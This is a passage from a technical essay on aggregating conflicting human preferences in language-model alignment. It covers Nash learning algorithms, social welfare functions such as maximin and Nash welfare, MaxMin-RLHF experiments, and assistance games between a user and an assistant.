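$$P_{\tau}(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first player pays for its own divergence and benefits when the second player diverges. The equilibrium of this game satisfies an equation that Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe as the common target of the Nash learning algorithms:

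$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^{*})/\tau\big)$$

This looks like the formula for the best policy in RLHF, except that the answer's win rate against the policy itself replaces the fixed reward. The value of an answer therefore depends on what other answers the model tends to give.

Without the penalty, ties can produce several equilibria. With it there is only one. Munos and colleagues prove this with general results about concave games, but the core of the argument fits in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the equation above shows that a player who leaves an equilibrium $\pi$ for some other policy $\rho$, while the opponent stays put, loses exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$. Suppose that $\pi$ and $\rho$ are both equilibria. Add the loss from leaving $\pi$ for $\rho$ to the loss from leaving $\rho$ for $\pi$. The penalties cancel and only win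 rates remain:

$$\big[P(\pi\succ\pi) - P(\rho\succ\pi)\big] + \big[P(\rho\succ\rho) - P(\pi\succ\rho)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - 1 = 0$$

Both divergences must then be zero, so $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the same policy. (It is enough to consider equilibria in which both players do the same thing, because the game is symmetric and zero-sum once 50% is subtracted from each win rate.)

In the original ankle example, with a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, a penalty weight of $\tau = 0.1$ yields 54% A, 41% B and 5% C, while $\tau = 0.01$ yields 99% A. These weights can't be compared directly with the $\beta$ of RLHF, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while fitted rewards can be any size.

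### Why self-play can go in circles

A computer can find the maximal lottery over three answers directly by linear programming. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so developers have to approach the equilibrium by repeated training.

The simplest way is self-play with multiplicative weights. At each step, the new policy multiplies every answer's probability by an exponential of its win rate against the current policy:

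$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. This family includes Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Swamy and co-authors introduced in 2024 and Maura-Rivero and colleagues used for the colours. A later method with a similar name, SPPO, does the update by regression. It trains the model until the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one matches $\alpha$ times the amount by which the answer's win rate exceeds 50%.

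In the original ankle example, self-play from equal shares first favours B, because B has the highest Borda score, which is an answer's win rate against an even mixture. But C loses badly and soon becomes rare. Once C's share falls below a ninth, A gains on B at every step, and the policy converges to A.

In a cycle, the policy never settles. Starting from equal shares, B gains first. As B becomes common, A does better because it beats B. A's rise then helps C, and C's rise helps B again. The policy can't even drift towards the equilibrium by luck. Call the equilibrium $p$ and measure the distance to it as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t)$. One step changes this distance by

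$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\alpha P(y\succ\pi_t)}\big] - \alpha\,P(p \succ \pi_t)$$

Every answer in the cycle ties with $p$, so the second term is $\alpha/2$. The first term is at least $\alpha/2$, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the policy's average win rate against itself is 50%. So the distance never shrinks, and it grows whenever the answers' win rates differ.

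The *average* of all the policies produced during training does converge. Multiplicative weights has a "no-regret" property: over many steps, the sequence of policies does almost as well as the best single answer would have done against the same opponents. Each policy plays against itself, so the sequence wins exactly half the time, and no single answer can win much more than half the time against the average policy. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the usual convergence rate, with the remaining error shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

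That average is awkward to use with a language model because developers would have to store every version and choose one at random for each reply. Averaging the networks' parameters takes little compute, and Munos and colleagues tried it in a variant called Nash-EMA, but it only approximates an average of the policies' probabilities.

### Algorithms whose latest policy converges

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, removes the need for an average by changing the opponent. Each step first blends the current policy with the reference policy,

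$$m_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha\tau}$$

and then improves the blend by competing against it:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; m_t(y)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,P(y \succ m_t)\big)$$

They prove that each step multiplies the distance to the penalised equilibrium by at most $1-\alpha\tau$ and adds an error of at most $2\alpha^2$. The blend causes the shrinkage, and the competition doesn't reverse it because the equilibrium never loses to any opponent in the penalised game. If the step size falls at the right rate, the latest policy's distance after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This worst-case bound can be very loose. With $\tau = 0.1$, it guarantees a distance of 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps.

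The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate probability for every answer. For real language models, Munos and colleagues sample one answer from the current model and another from a blended model, then reward the first with its estimated win rate against the second, minus the penalty. Blending the probabilities of whole answers is impractical, so they blend the probabilities of each word fragment instead. The resulting opponent differs somewhat from the one in the proof, and they leave the analysis of that difference to later work.

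INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation) trains a policy to beat its current version while pulling each update towards the reference policy. Its main advantage is that it needs only a winner and a loser from pairs of answers that the current policy has generated, whereas estimating an answer's win rate against a whole policy takes many comparisons. It trains the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to a blend of the current and reference policies, towards a constant. Wu and colleagues prove for their generalisation of INPO that this loss has the same solution as the loss with explicit win rates. Intuitively, this is because an answer wins labelled pairs exactly as often as it beats the policy that supplies its opponents.

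Pulling the policy towards the reference can make it spiral inward instead of circling. For a closely related algorithm, Munos and colleagues cite a proof that the latest policy converges, but the speed depends on the smallest probability that the reference gives to any possible answer, which is minuscule in a language model. Their own bound for Nash-MD doesn't depend on that probability.

EGPO (extragradient preference optimisation) takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates to take the real step. In the cycle above, the distance from equal shares to the equilibrium is 0.1429. An ordinary self-play step of size 1 raises it to 0.1436, while an EGPO step of the same size lowers it to 0.1423. The trial step moves towards B, so the win rates measured against the trial policy lead the real step to put more weight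 on A.

Proximal-point methods solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference policy, and repeat. In the original ankle example with $\tau = 0.1$, the first solution gives A 54% of the time, the second 67% and the third 77%, and the sequence approaches the maximal lottery without needing a tiny penalty. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) works similarly. A drawback of these methods is that the penalty gradually stops keeping the policy close to the original reference.

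### Three ways to change the game

All of these algorithms pit one policy against one opponent and score the result by average win rate. Researchers have changed each part of this setup.

Wu and colleagues argue that training against one opponent at a time makes the policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. Their method, MNPO, has a policy compete against several others at once. For each response, the update multiplies the geometric average of the opponents' probabilities by an exponential of the average win rate against them. When the only opponent is the current policy, this is ordinary self-play. The extra opponents are past versions of the same model, weighted by the developers, so they don't add new points of view. The average policy converges as long as all players share one preference model.

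Wu and colleagues also let each player have a separate reward model, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. This comes closest to representing different interests in the game, but one player's gain then no longer equals another's loss, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. In their main version, they trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model over three rounds with preferences from a single reward model. Because a reward model gives each answer a score, those preferences could not contain the cycles that motivate the method.

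In Stackelberg learning, one player (the leader) answers first, and the other (the follower) sees that answer before replying. The name comes from an economic model in which one firm commits to a quantity before its competitor does. In the cycle above, the follower can beat any answer. Replying with C holds A to 45%, replying with A holds B to 40%, and replying with B holds C to 30%, so the leader does best with A. Randomising no longer helps, because the follower sees which answer came up. Without a penalty, the leader therefore learns to give the answer whose worst defeat is smallest, and the follower learns to improve on a given answer. An assistant could use the follower for a second attempt when a user rejects the first. If the first answer was A, the follower would offer C, which 55% of users prefer to A.

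Horwitz and colleagues model risk-averse players by replacing the average win rate with a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight. One such measure averages only the worst fraction of results. Suppose that in the original ankle example the opponent gives all three answers equally often. B has the highest average win rate, 63%, compared with 53% for A. But in B's worst third of cases it meets A and wins only 45% of the time, while in A's worst third it meets itself and wins 50%. A player who looks only at the worst third therefore prefers A.

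This change could have doubled the cost of training. In the ordinary game the two players' results always add up to one, so a single model can play both sides, and risk aversion generally breaks that balance. Horwitz and colleagues prove that it survives in a weaker form that is still enough for self-play, provided that adding a constant to every outcome shifts the measure by the same constant. (They also use a leader and a follower, but their follower only corrects a statistical bias in the risk estimates and doesn't write answers.)

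Their motivation is that averages hide people who are badly served. The version they mainly analyse doesn't address this directly, because it protects against unlucky draws of the opponent's answer, while each win rate still averages over the whole population. In the ankle example, it moves the policy towards the answer that 45% of users rank last. Their general framework also allows risk aversion across groups of annotators, which fits the motivation much better but requires developers to know which group each judgement comes from.

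### When 51% is enough

Nash learning has an obvious drawback. Where a Condorcet winner exists, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that answer, however thin the majority. In the original ankle example, 55% of users get their favourite answer every time and the other 45% get the one they like least, and the same would happen with a 51% majority. In a cycle, the policy responds smoothly to small changes in preferences, but with only two answers the whole policy flips when support crosses 50%.

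A policy could instead give each answer as often as people rank it first, which is 55% A, 40% B and 5% C. People prefer a policy that always gives A to this proportional one by only 52 to 48, but that margin is enough to rule out the proportional policy as an equilibrium. The KL penalty softens this result by keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy, whatever answers the reference policy gives, which has nothing to do with fairness.

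Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept the consequence. In their example with the colours, three of five people put blue first, and they argue that blue is therefore what the model should answer. A defender can add that any other fixed choice would override more people than it satisfied, and that the Borda count doesn't reliably protect minorities either, as the Pell Grant example showed. Favouring a minority because it cares more would take information that plain comparisons don't record. (Among rules that see only anonymous comparisons, Nash learning in fact has the best worst-case guarantee for average utility, as Gölz and colleagues prove under the Bradley–Terry model.)

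This is a good reply to someone who prefers the standard method, but a weaker one to someone who would alternate between answers or collect better information. Context helps with some disagreements, since each prompt has its own game, and a runner who adds "please explain why" changes which answer wins. People who lose on one prompt may also win on the next, but this only evens out if different people are in the minority on different prompts. Someone who always wants reasons but never thinks to ask for them could lose by 55 to 45 every time.

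## The case for maximising an explicit measure of welfare across people

Someone whose preferred answer loses by 55 to 45 on every prompt may barely notice, or may find the assistant useless. The win rates are the same in both cases, so both produce the same pooled reward and the same equilibrium between answers. Advocates of explicit welfare want developers to estimate how much answers are worth to different people, state openly how they weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and train the policy accordingly.

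Their main argument is that developers already make this trade-off. A pooled reward ranks answers by Borda score, or by Copeland's rule if the developer kept only majority labels, and few developers chose either rule deliberately. Halpern and colleagues argue that the training objective alone isn't enough to judge whether such a rule is good.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which pooling users' comparisons loses the useful information. Half the users value answers P, Q and R at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each answer wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so a pooled reward scores all three equally. Chance in the data may then tip the policy towards P or R, either of which is worth nothing to half the users. A developer who keeps the two groups' comparisons separate can see that Q is worth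 0.5 to everyone.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whose utilities count, and how much.
2. Find those people or groups in the comparison data.
3. Estimate a reward for each of them.
4. Put the rewards on a common scale.
5. Choose a social welfare function.
6. Train one policy to maximise it, usually with a KL penalty.

Some of these steps are ordinary statistics and engineering. Deciding who counts and how to trade people off are value judgements, and the procedure makes somebody write them down. (If every group could have its own assistant, nobody would need a welfare function. The problem arises when one policy has to serve them all.)

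Even the choice between counting people and counting groups can change the outcome. In the ankle example, the one-line verdict (A) beats the verdict with reasons (B) because 55% of users prefer it. If each of the three groups gets one vote, whatever its size, B beats both A and the two-page survey (C) by two to one. Zhong and colleagues weight parties equally in this way. For preferences that may be cyclic, they average the parties' margins and look for a maximal lottery. In the ankle example, the maximal lottery always picks B when groups are weighted equally and A when people are.

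### One family of rules

The three best-known welfare functions belong to one family with a single parameter $\rho$, which sets how much inequality matters:

$$W_\rho(u_1,\dots,u_M) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} u_m^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_M$ are the utilities of the $M$ parties, all positive. With $\rho = 1$ the formula is the average, or utilitarian welfare. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, and as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility, or maximin welfare. Economists call this the "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) family. Zhong and colleagues report that any welfare function satisfying six standard axioms ranks outcomes the same way as some member of this family.

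The parameter $\rho$ controls how much a small gain in utility counts for people at different levels. A gain to someone with utility $u$ raises welfare in proportion to $u^{\rho-1}$. Under the average, the gain counts the same for everyone. Under Nash welfare, it counts twice as much for someone with utility 1 as for someone with utility 2, and with $\rho = -1$ it counts four times as much.

Suppose answer Y gives everyone a utility of 2, while answer Z gives half the users 3.4 and the other half 1:

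| $\rho$ | Welfare of Y | Welfare of Z | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2 | 2.20 | Z |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.02 | Z |
| 0 (Nash) | 2 | 1.84 | Y |
| −1 | 2 | 1.55 | Y |
| −∞ (maximin) | 2 | 1 | Y |

The preferred answer changes at a $\rho$ of about 0.44. Two developers who agree on every user's utility can therefore still disagree about which answer to train for, and they can trace their disagreement to their choice of $\rho$.

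A classic argument for the average is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If society's preferences over gambles obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Nash welfare and maximin break these axioms. Under the axioms, someone who is indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent to tossing a coin between them. But in the example with P, Q and R, P and R each score zero under both rules, while a coin toss between them scores 0.5, because it gives each half of the users 0.5 on average. A defender of Nash welfare can reply that the coin toss is fairer than giving one side everything, and that the axioms should allow for this.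 I find it hard to call that reply unreasonable, but accepting it means giving up the theorem.

### What happens when the units change

Utilities have no natural unit, and the welfare functions differ in how much that matters. Take Y and Z again, and change only the numbers that describe the second half of the users, who get 2 from Y and 1 from Z:

| Change to the second half's utilities | Average picks | Nash picks | Maximin picks |
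|---|---|---|---|
| None | Z | Y | Y |
| Multiply by 10 | Y | Y | Z |
| Add 10 | Z | Z | Z |

These users still prefer Y to Z in every row. The multiplication leaves the result unchanged only under Nash welfare, and the addition does so only under the average. Zhong and colleagues give the general result that, within the family, only Nash welfare is unaffected by rescaling one party's utilities and only the average is unaffected by shifting them.

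Rewards fitted to comparisons have no fixed zero, so a developer can add 10 to all of one group's rewards without changing any predicted choice. This doesn't affect which policy has the highest average reward, but it can change which is best under Nash welfare or maximin. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's reward, large enough to keep all the values positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. They also describe an older remedy, the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains over a baseline. The reference policy would be a natural baseline for an assistant, since each group's gain would then be its improvement over the model before preference training.

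Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a different family:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\gamma(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\gamma r_i}\Big)$$

It also ranges from the lowest reward ($\gamma \to -\infty$) through the average ($\gamma \to 0$) to the highest ($\gamma \to \infty$). Rewards can be negative, and adding the same amount to everyone's reward never changes the choice. With $\gamma = -1$, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1.61. Adding 10 to everyone's reward raises the scores to 12 and 11.61, so Y is still chosen, whereas Nash welfare would switch to Z (12.14 against 12). In exchange, Park and colleagues give up independence of scale, so multiplying rewards by a constant can change the choice.

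Their rule also merges people's rewards for each answer before averaging over answers, while Zhong and colleagues first average each party's utility over all prompts and answers. In the example with P, Q and R, tossing a coin between P and R is exactly as good as Q if the developer averages first, but worse than Q if the developer combines people's rewards answer by answer with a negative $\gamma$. Averaging first suits someone who thinks that a win on one prompt can make up for a loss on another, and it counts a group that loses every time as badly off.

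Park and colleagues also propose that people report a probability for each answer, such as 60% and 40%, to show how much they like it, instead of only choosing one. If one person reports 60/40 and another 20/80, the geometric mean of their reports, rescaled to total 100%, is 38/62. Averaging the Bradley–Terry rewards implied by the two reports gives the same result. This assumes that a more lopsided report means a stronger preference, and that the same percentage reflects the same strength of preference in different people.

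### Finding the groups

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which party made each comparison. A party can be one person or an organised group with several annotators. Many data sets don't record this, and even when they do, annotators' nationality or age may have little to do with the kind of answers they prefer.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the choices themselves using expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some data are missing. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with a reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most likely, refits each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle.

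This requires several comparisons from each person and a record of which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose one reward model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a user's choices and another assigns 0.4. One choice is then 1.75 times as likely under the first model as under the second, and ten choices together are about 270 times as likely.

Park and colleagues prove that dividing people into more clusters reduces the bias from lumping different people together but increases the error from fitting each reward to less data. They tested clustering on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 comparisons from each of the five annotators who had made the most. With Llama 3 8B as the base, a model with two clusters and a model with a separate reward for each annotator both predicted the annotators' choices significantly better than a single reward did. This is good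 evidence that real annotators differ in ways a model can learn, though few annotators make that many comparisons. Park and colleagues show only sample outputs for combining rewards, and the rewards they combine are for accuracy, coverage and coherence, not for different people.

Wrong labels do most harm to small groups. If 5% of users belong to a minority and the developer mislabels a tenth of everyone else as members, the mislabelled people make up about two-thirds of the supposed minority, and its fitted reward mostly reflects the majority's tastes. If the labels are random, every group has the same fitted reward, and all the welfare functions give the same result as the pooled reward. A developer with bad labels may therefore gain little over the standard method while believing that the minority is protected.

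### MaxMin-RLHF

Once they have a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy for the group that is doing worst:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In each round, the method calculates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and makes an ordinary reinforcement-learning update to increase that group's reward. The group with the lowest average can change from round to round. Because the method compares rewards directly across groups, its result depends on the zero point and unit the developer has set for each group's reward.

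They motivate it with what they call an impossibility result. The policy trained on a pooled reward falls short of a given group's ideal policy, by an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. The name slightly overstates the result, because any single policy, including a maximin policy, must fall short of somebody's ideal when the ideals differ. The theorem does establish that, under pooling, small and unusual groups can expect to bear more of the shortfall.

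The smaller MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2 to generate film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. RLHF with a single reward produced very positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment shows that pooling preferences into one reward can neglect a minority even when serving it would leave the majority almost as satisfied.

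The larger experiment used Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. For each of three pairs of contrasting preferences, Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 users from two groups, and after four rounds the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group. They also trained single reward models on data with different proportions of the two groups. When the groups were equal, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

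They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original Tulu model on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates for the two groups in each pair:

| Preference pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
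| Third | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority is 10 to 15 points higher than that of the single reward trained on lopsided data. But the users in the MaxMin-RLHF runs seem to have been evenly split, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There, MaxMin-RLHF leads by 8 points for one group and by 1 to 3 points for the other five. A win rate from 50 independent comparisons has a standard error of about seven points, so most of these leads could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show how well the sorting would work with a small minority, which is the case that motivates the method.

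### When the worst-off group is tiny

Maximin takes no account of how many people are in the worst-off group. Give the three groups in the ankle example these invented utilities, which fit their rankings:

| Share of users | A (one line) | B (with reasons) | C (two pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

If the assistant must always give the same answer, maximin picks C, whose lowest utility is 1.5, over B, whose lowest is 1. Everybody then gets two pages because 5% of users want them, although the other 95% prefer B. The average utility per person is 2.63 for B and 1.78 for C. Nash welfare also favours B if each person has equal weight, but it favours C if each group does, so a developer can give a tiny group a lot of power without using maximin.

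If the assistant may alternate, maximin gives B half the time and C half the time. *MPO* explains the balance of power behind this result.

 

*MPO* (2025), which is unrelated to the magnetic preference optimisation described earlier, treats maximin as a generalisation of a simpler method. In that method, the developer gives each group's reward a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum. Maximin amounts to choosing the weights that make the best achievable sum as low as possible. In the ankle example, this gives two-thirds of the weight to the 55% of users, one-third to the 5%, and none to the 40%.

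Once a policy has been trained for each group, developers can also try different weights without training a new model each time. With a KL penalty, the best policy for any set of weights can be computed by multiplying the probabilities that the groups' individually best policies give an answer, each raised to the power of its group's weight, and rescaling. Zhong and colleagues describe this method in *MPO* as combining policies already trained for different preferences.

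Maximin is also sensitive to mistakes about the worst-off group. Suppose B's true value to the 5% is 1.6, but the developer estimates it as 1 from a handful of comparisons. Maximin would then pick C for everybody, when it would have picked B using the true figure. The same mistake changes B's average over people by only 0.03. Small groups usually supply the least data, so the estimates maximin depends on most tend to be the least accurate.

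Zhong and colleagues handle uncertain rewards pessimistically. They work out which rewards are plausible for each party given its comparisons, score every policy by its welfare under the least favourable of them, and choose the policy with the highest score. This keeps the policy from favouring an answer that looks good only because few people have judged it. It doesn't solve the problem of small groups, though, since a group can rank last because the developer knows little about it. If the estimate for B is 1.6 with a margin of error of 0.3, the pessimistic value is 1.3, and maximin again picks C, whose value to the 55% is a well-measured 1.5.

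More data per group is the obvious cure, and Zhong and colleagues show how groups can share some of it. They assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of a few features that all parties have in common, and that only the weights differ. With $n$ comparisons per party, $M$ parties, $d$ raw features and $k$ shared ones, the error in a party's estimated reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

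$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(k^2 + \frac{d\,k^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The middle term comes from having to learn the shared features, a burden the parties split between them. When parties supply different amounts of data, $n$ is the smallest amount, so the party with the least data limits the guarantee. The bound on lost welfare has the same form for the average, Nash welfare and maximin, so a developer has no general statistical reason to prefer one of them.

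Zhong and colleagues tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, 24 raw features and 3 shared ones. Separate estimation would need 576 numbers, and the shared approach 144. The shared approach lost the least Nash welfare at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Separate estimates improved with more data but stayed behind, while a pooled reward kept a substantial gap however much data it had. The data were generated to fit the paper's own assumptions and no language model was used, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how a real assistant would turn out.

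A defender of explicit welfare can also avoid maximin's extremes by choosing a moderate $\rho$ and counting people, or by maximising the average subject to a floor. With a floor of 1.5 on each group's utility in the ankle example, the best policy gives B three-quarters of the time and C one-quarter of the time. The average over people is then 2.41, and the small group's utility rises from 1 to 1.5.

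### One vector for everyone's welfare

Floors like this are hard to impose on a model's parameters, because welfare depends on the parameters in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a developer can instead work with the model's effects, summarised in a single "impact" vector.

They assume that fixed features describe every answer and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Write $\theta_n$ for person $n$'s weights. In use, the model repeatedly faces a prompt $z$ with two possible answers, whose features differ by a vector $\alpha_z$, and it picks the first with probability $p_z$. Its impact is

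$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac12)\big]$$

The vector $\psi$ is the average change in each feature compared with choosing by coin toss. Person $n$'s gain over the coin toss is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, the sum of these changes, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

For example, suppose the features are brevity and thoroughness, and two prompts are equally common. On the first, the short answer scores 2 higher than the long one on brevity and 1 lower on thoroughness. On the second, it scores 1 higher on brevity and 3 lower on thoroughness. A model that always chooses the short answer on the first prompt and the long one on the second has an impact of $(0.25,\ 0.5)$. A user who cares only about brevity gains 0.25, a user who cares only about thoroughness gains 0.5, and a user who gives both a weight of 1 gains 0.75. We can calculate the effect on another user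 from the same impact and that user's weights, without going back to the individual answers.

The average of the users' gains is also linear in the impact vector. To maximise it, the developer averages the users' weights and has the model choose whichever answer scores higher under that average. With one user who values only brevity and one who values only thoroughness, this produces the policy just described. Their average gain is 0.375, compared with 0.125 from always giving the long answer.

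The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are the impacts of policies that choose with certainty. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact inside the shape corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's parameters (ignoring directions that no prompt depends on), so a developer can choose an impact first and then find the model that produces it. Impacts on the boundary need parameters that grow without limit, so a real model can only approach them.

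Requiring a minimum gain for one person cuts the shape along a straight line, which leaves the problem just as easy. Raising a shared minimum for everyone until no policy can meet a higher one gives the maximin policy. In the example, that policy always gives the short answer on the first prompt and gives it 12.5% of the time on the second, and both users gain 0.3125. The logarithm of Nash welfare is concave wherever everybody gains, so standard methods can find its maximum too, even though Nash welfare isn't linear in the impact vector.

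This simplicity depends on several assumptions. The features must capture everything people care about. Adding features makes this more plausible, because the weighted sum can represent more complicated tastes, but the developer then has more weights to estimate for each person. The developer must also know which prompts the model will face, because a different mix of prompts gives a different impact. People's weights must be on a common scale before they are averaged. Finally, the model is assumed to choose between two given answers. That assumption fits a programme that allocates donor kidneys, one of the four kinds of decision Wojtowicz and colleagues use to illustrate their rules, much better than it fits an assistant that can write almost anything.

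## The case for treating the conversation as a game between user and assistant

The runners with twisted ankles disagree about which answer is best, but each needs only one. Much of this conflict arises because the assistant has to choose an answer without knowing which runner is asking. If it could find out, by asking a question or noticing hints in how the runner writes, it could give the one-line verdict to those who want it and longer answers to the rest.

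Standard preference optimisation can undervalue clarifying questions, because a rater who compares single replies sees the delay a question causes but not the better answer that would have followed. Some researchers therefore model the conversation as a game in which the user and the assistant are the players and each message is a move. They disagree about whether the assistant should have a payoff of its own.

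### Assistance games: one payoff for both players

In an assistance game, both players receive the user's payoff, but only the user knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors set out the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Write $\theta$ for what the user wants. The user knows $\theta$, while the assistant starts with only a probability for each value it could take. Both players then try to maximise

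$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the conversation at turn $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^A_t$ are the user's and the assistant's moves, $R$ is the payoff, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. The assistant has no interest of its own to weigh against the user's. Its only reason to learn about $\theta$ is that a better guess leads to better replies.

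The ankle example shows how much a clarifying question can be worth. With the utilities used earlier to illustrate maximin, an assistant that always gives the verdict with reasons (B) averages about 2.63. If it first asks how much detail the runner wants and gets a truthful reply, it can give every group its favourite answer. That answer is worth 2.8 to the 55% and 3 to everyone else, for an average of 2.89. Asking is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes lower each runner's utility by less than about a quarter of a point. The question's value comes entirely from the answers it makes possible, so nobody has to decide in advance how good clarifying questions are.

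The benefit of asking is uneven, though. The 55% gain 0.3 and the 5% gain 2, but the 40% would have received B anyway and only lose time. An assistant that asks whenever the expected gain outweighs the expected loss of time is averaging over the people it might be talking to. If its beliefs match the population, this average is utilitarian welfare with each person counted equally. Treating the conversation as a game makes the conflict between users much smaller but doesn't remove it.

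Users also have a reason to help the assistant understand them. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors show that a person who simply acts as they would alone may do worse than one who acts in a way that teaches the machine what they want. A runner who wants a one-line answer, for example, might add "yes or no?" to the message. But if the assistant ignores such hints, users have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the assistant then has no reason to start paying attention to phrasing. Neither side can do better by changing alone, so even players with identical payoffs can get stuck in a poor equilibrium.

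The main obstacle has been computation, since the assistant has to predict how people will behave and plan while uncertain about the goal. Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors made progress in 2025 with AssistanceZero. Their assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures the person wants. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through future moves, with a network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. It outperformed imitation learning and reinforcement learning without planning, and it reduced the number of actions human participants needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. Open conversation is harder because people's goals are much more difficult to describe than an arrangement of blocks.

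### A payoff for the model

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the model its own payoff. They had first tried training a language model directly on classic games such as bargaining, but its rewards varied widely and never stabilized. GTAlign instead has the model describe each conversation as a game before it replies.

The user can ask a vague question or a detailed one. The model can give a direct answer, ask a clarifying question, or give an answer and add a question that extends the conversation, such as an offer to expand on one point. That makes six combinations, each with a payoff for the user and one for the large language model (LLM). Zhu and colleagues illustrate them with these numbers, the user's first:

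| | Direct answer | Answer plus question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Detailed question | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

A table like this is called a payoff matrix. For each prompt, the model writes its own matrix as part of its reasoning, in four steps:

1. It describes in a few sentences how each kind of reply would affect the user and the model, including the risk of error and the time and computing cost.
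2. It writes down the six pairs of payoffs.
3. It analyses the matrix and selects the combination with the highest social welfare.
4. It writes the kind of reply that belongs to that combination. This last part is the answer presented to the user.

Zhu and colleagues define social welfare as the geometric mean of the two payoffs, which is Nash welfare for two parties. By this measure, the best combination in the matrix above is a detailed question followed by an answer plus a question, which has a geometric mean of 3.

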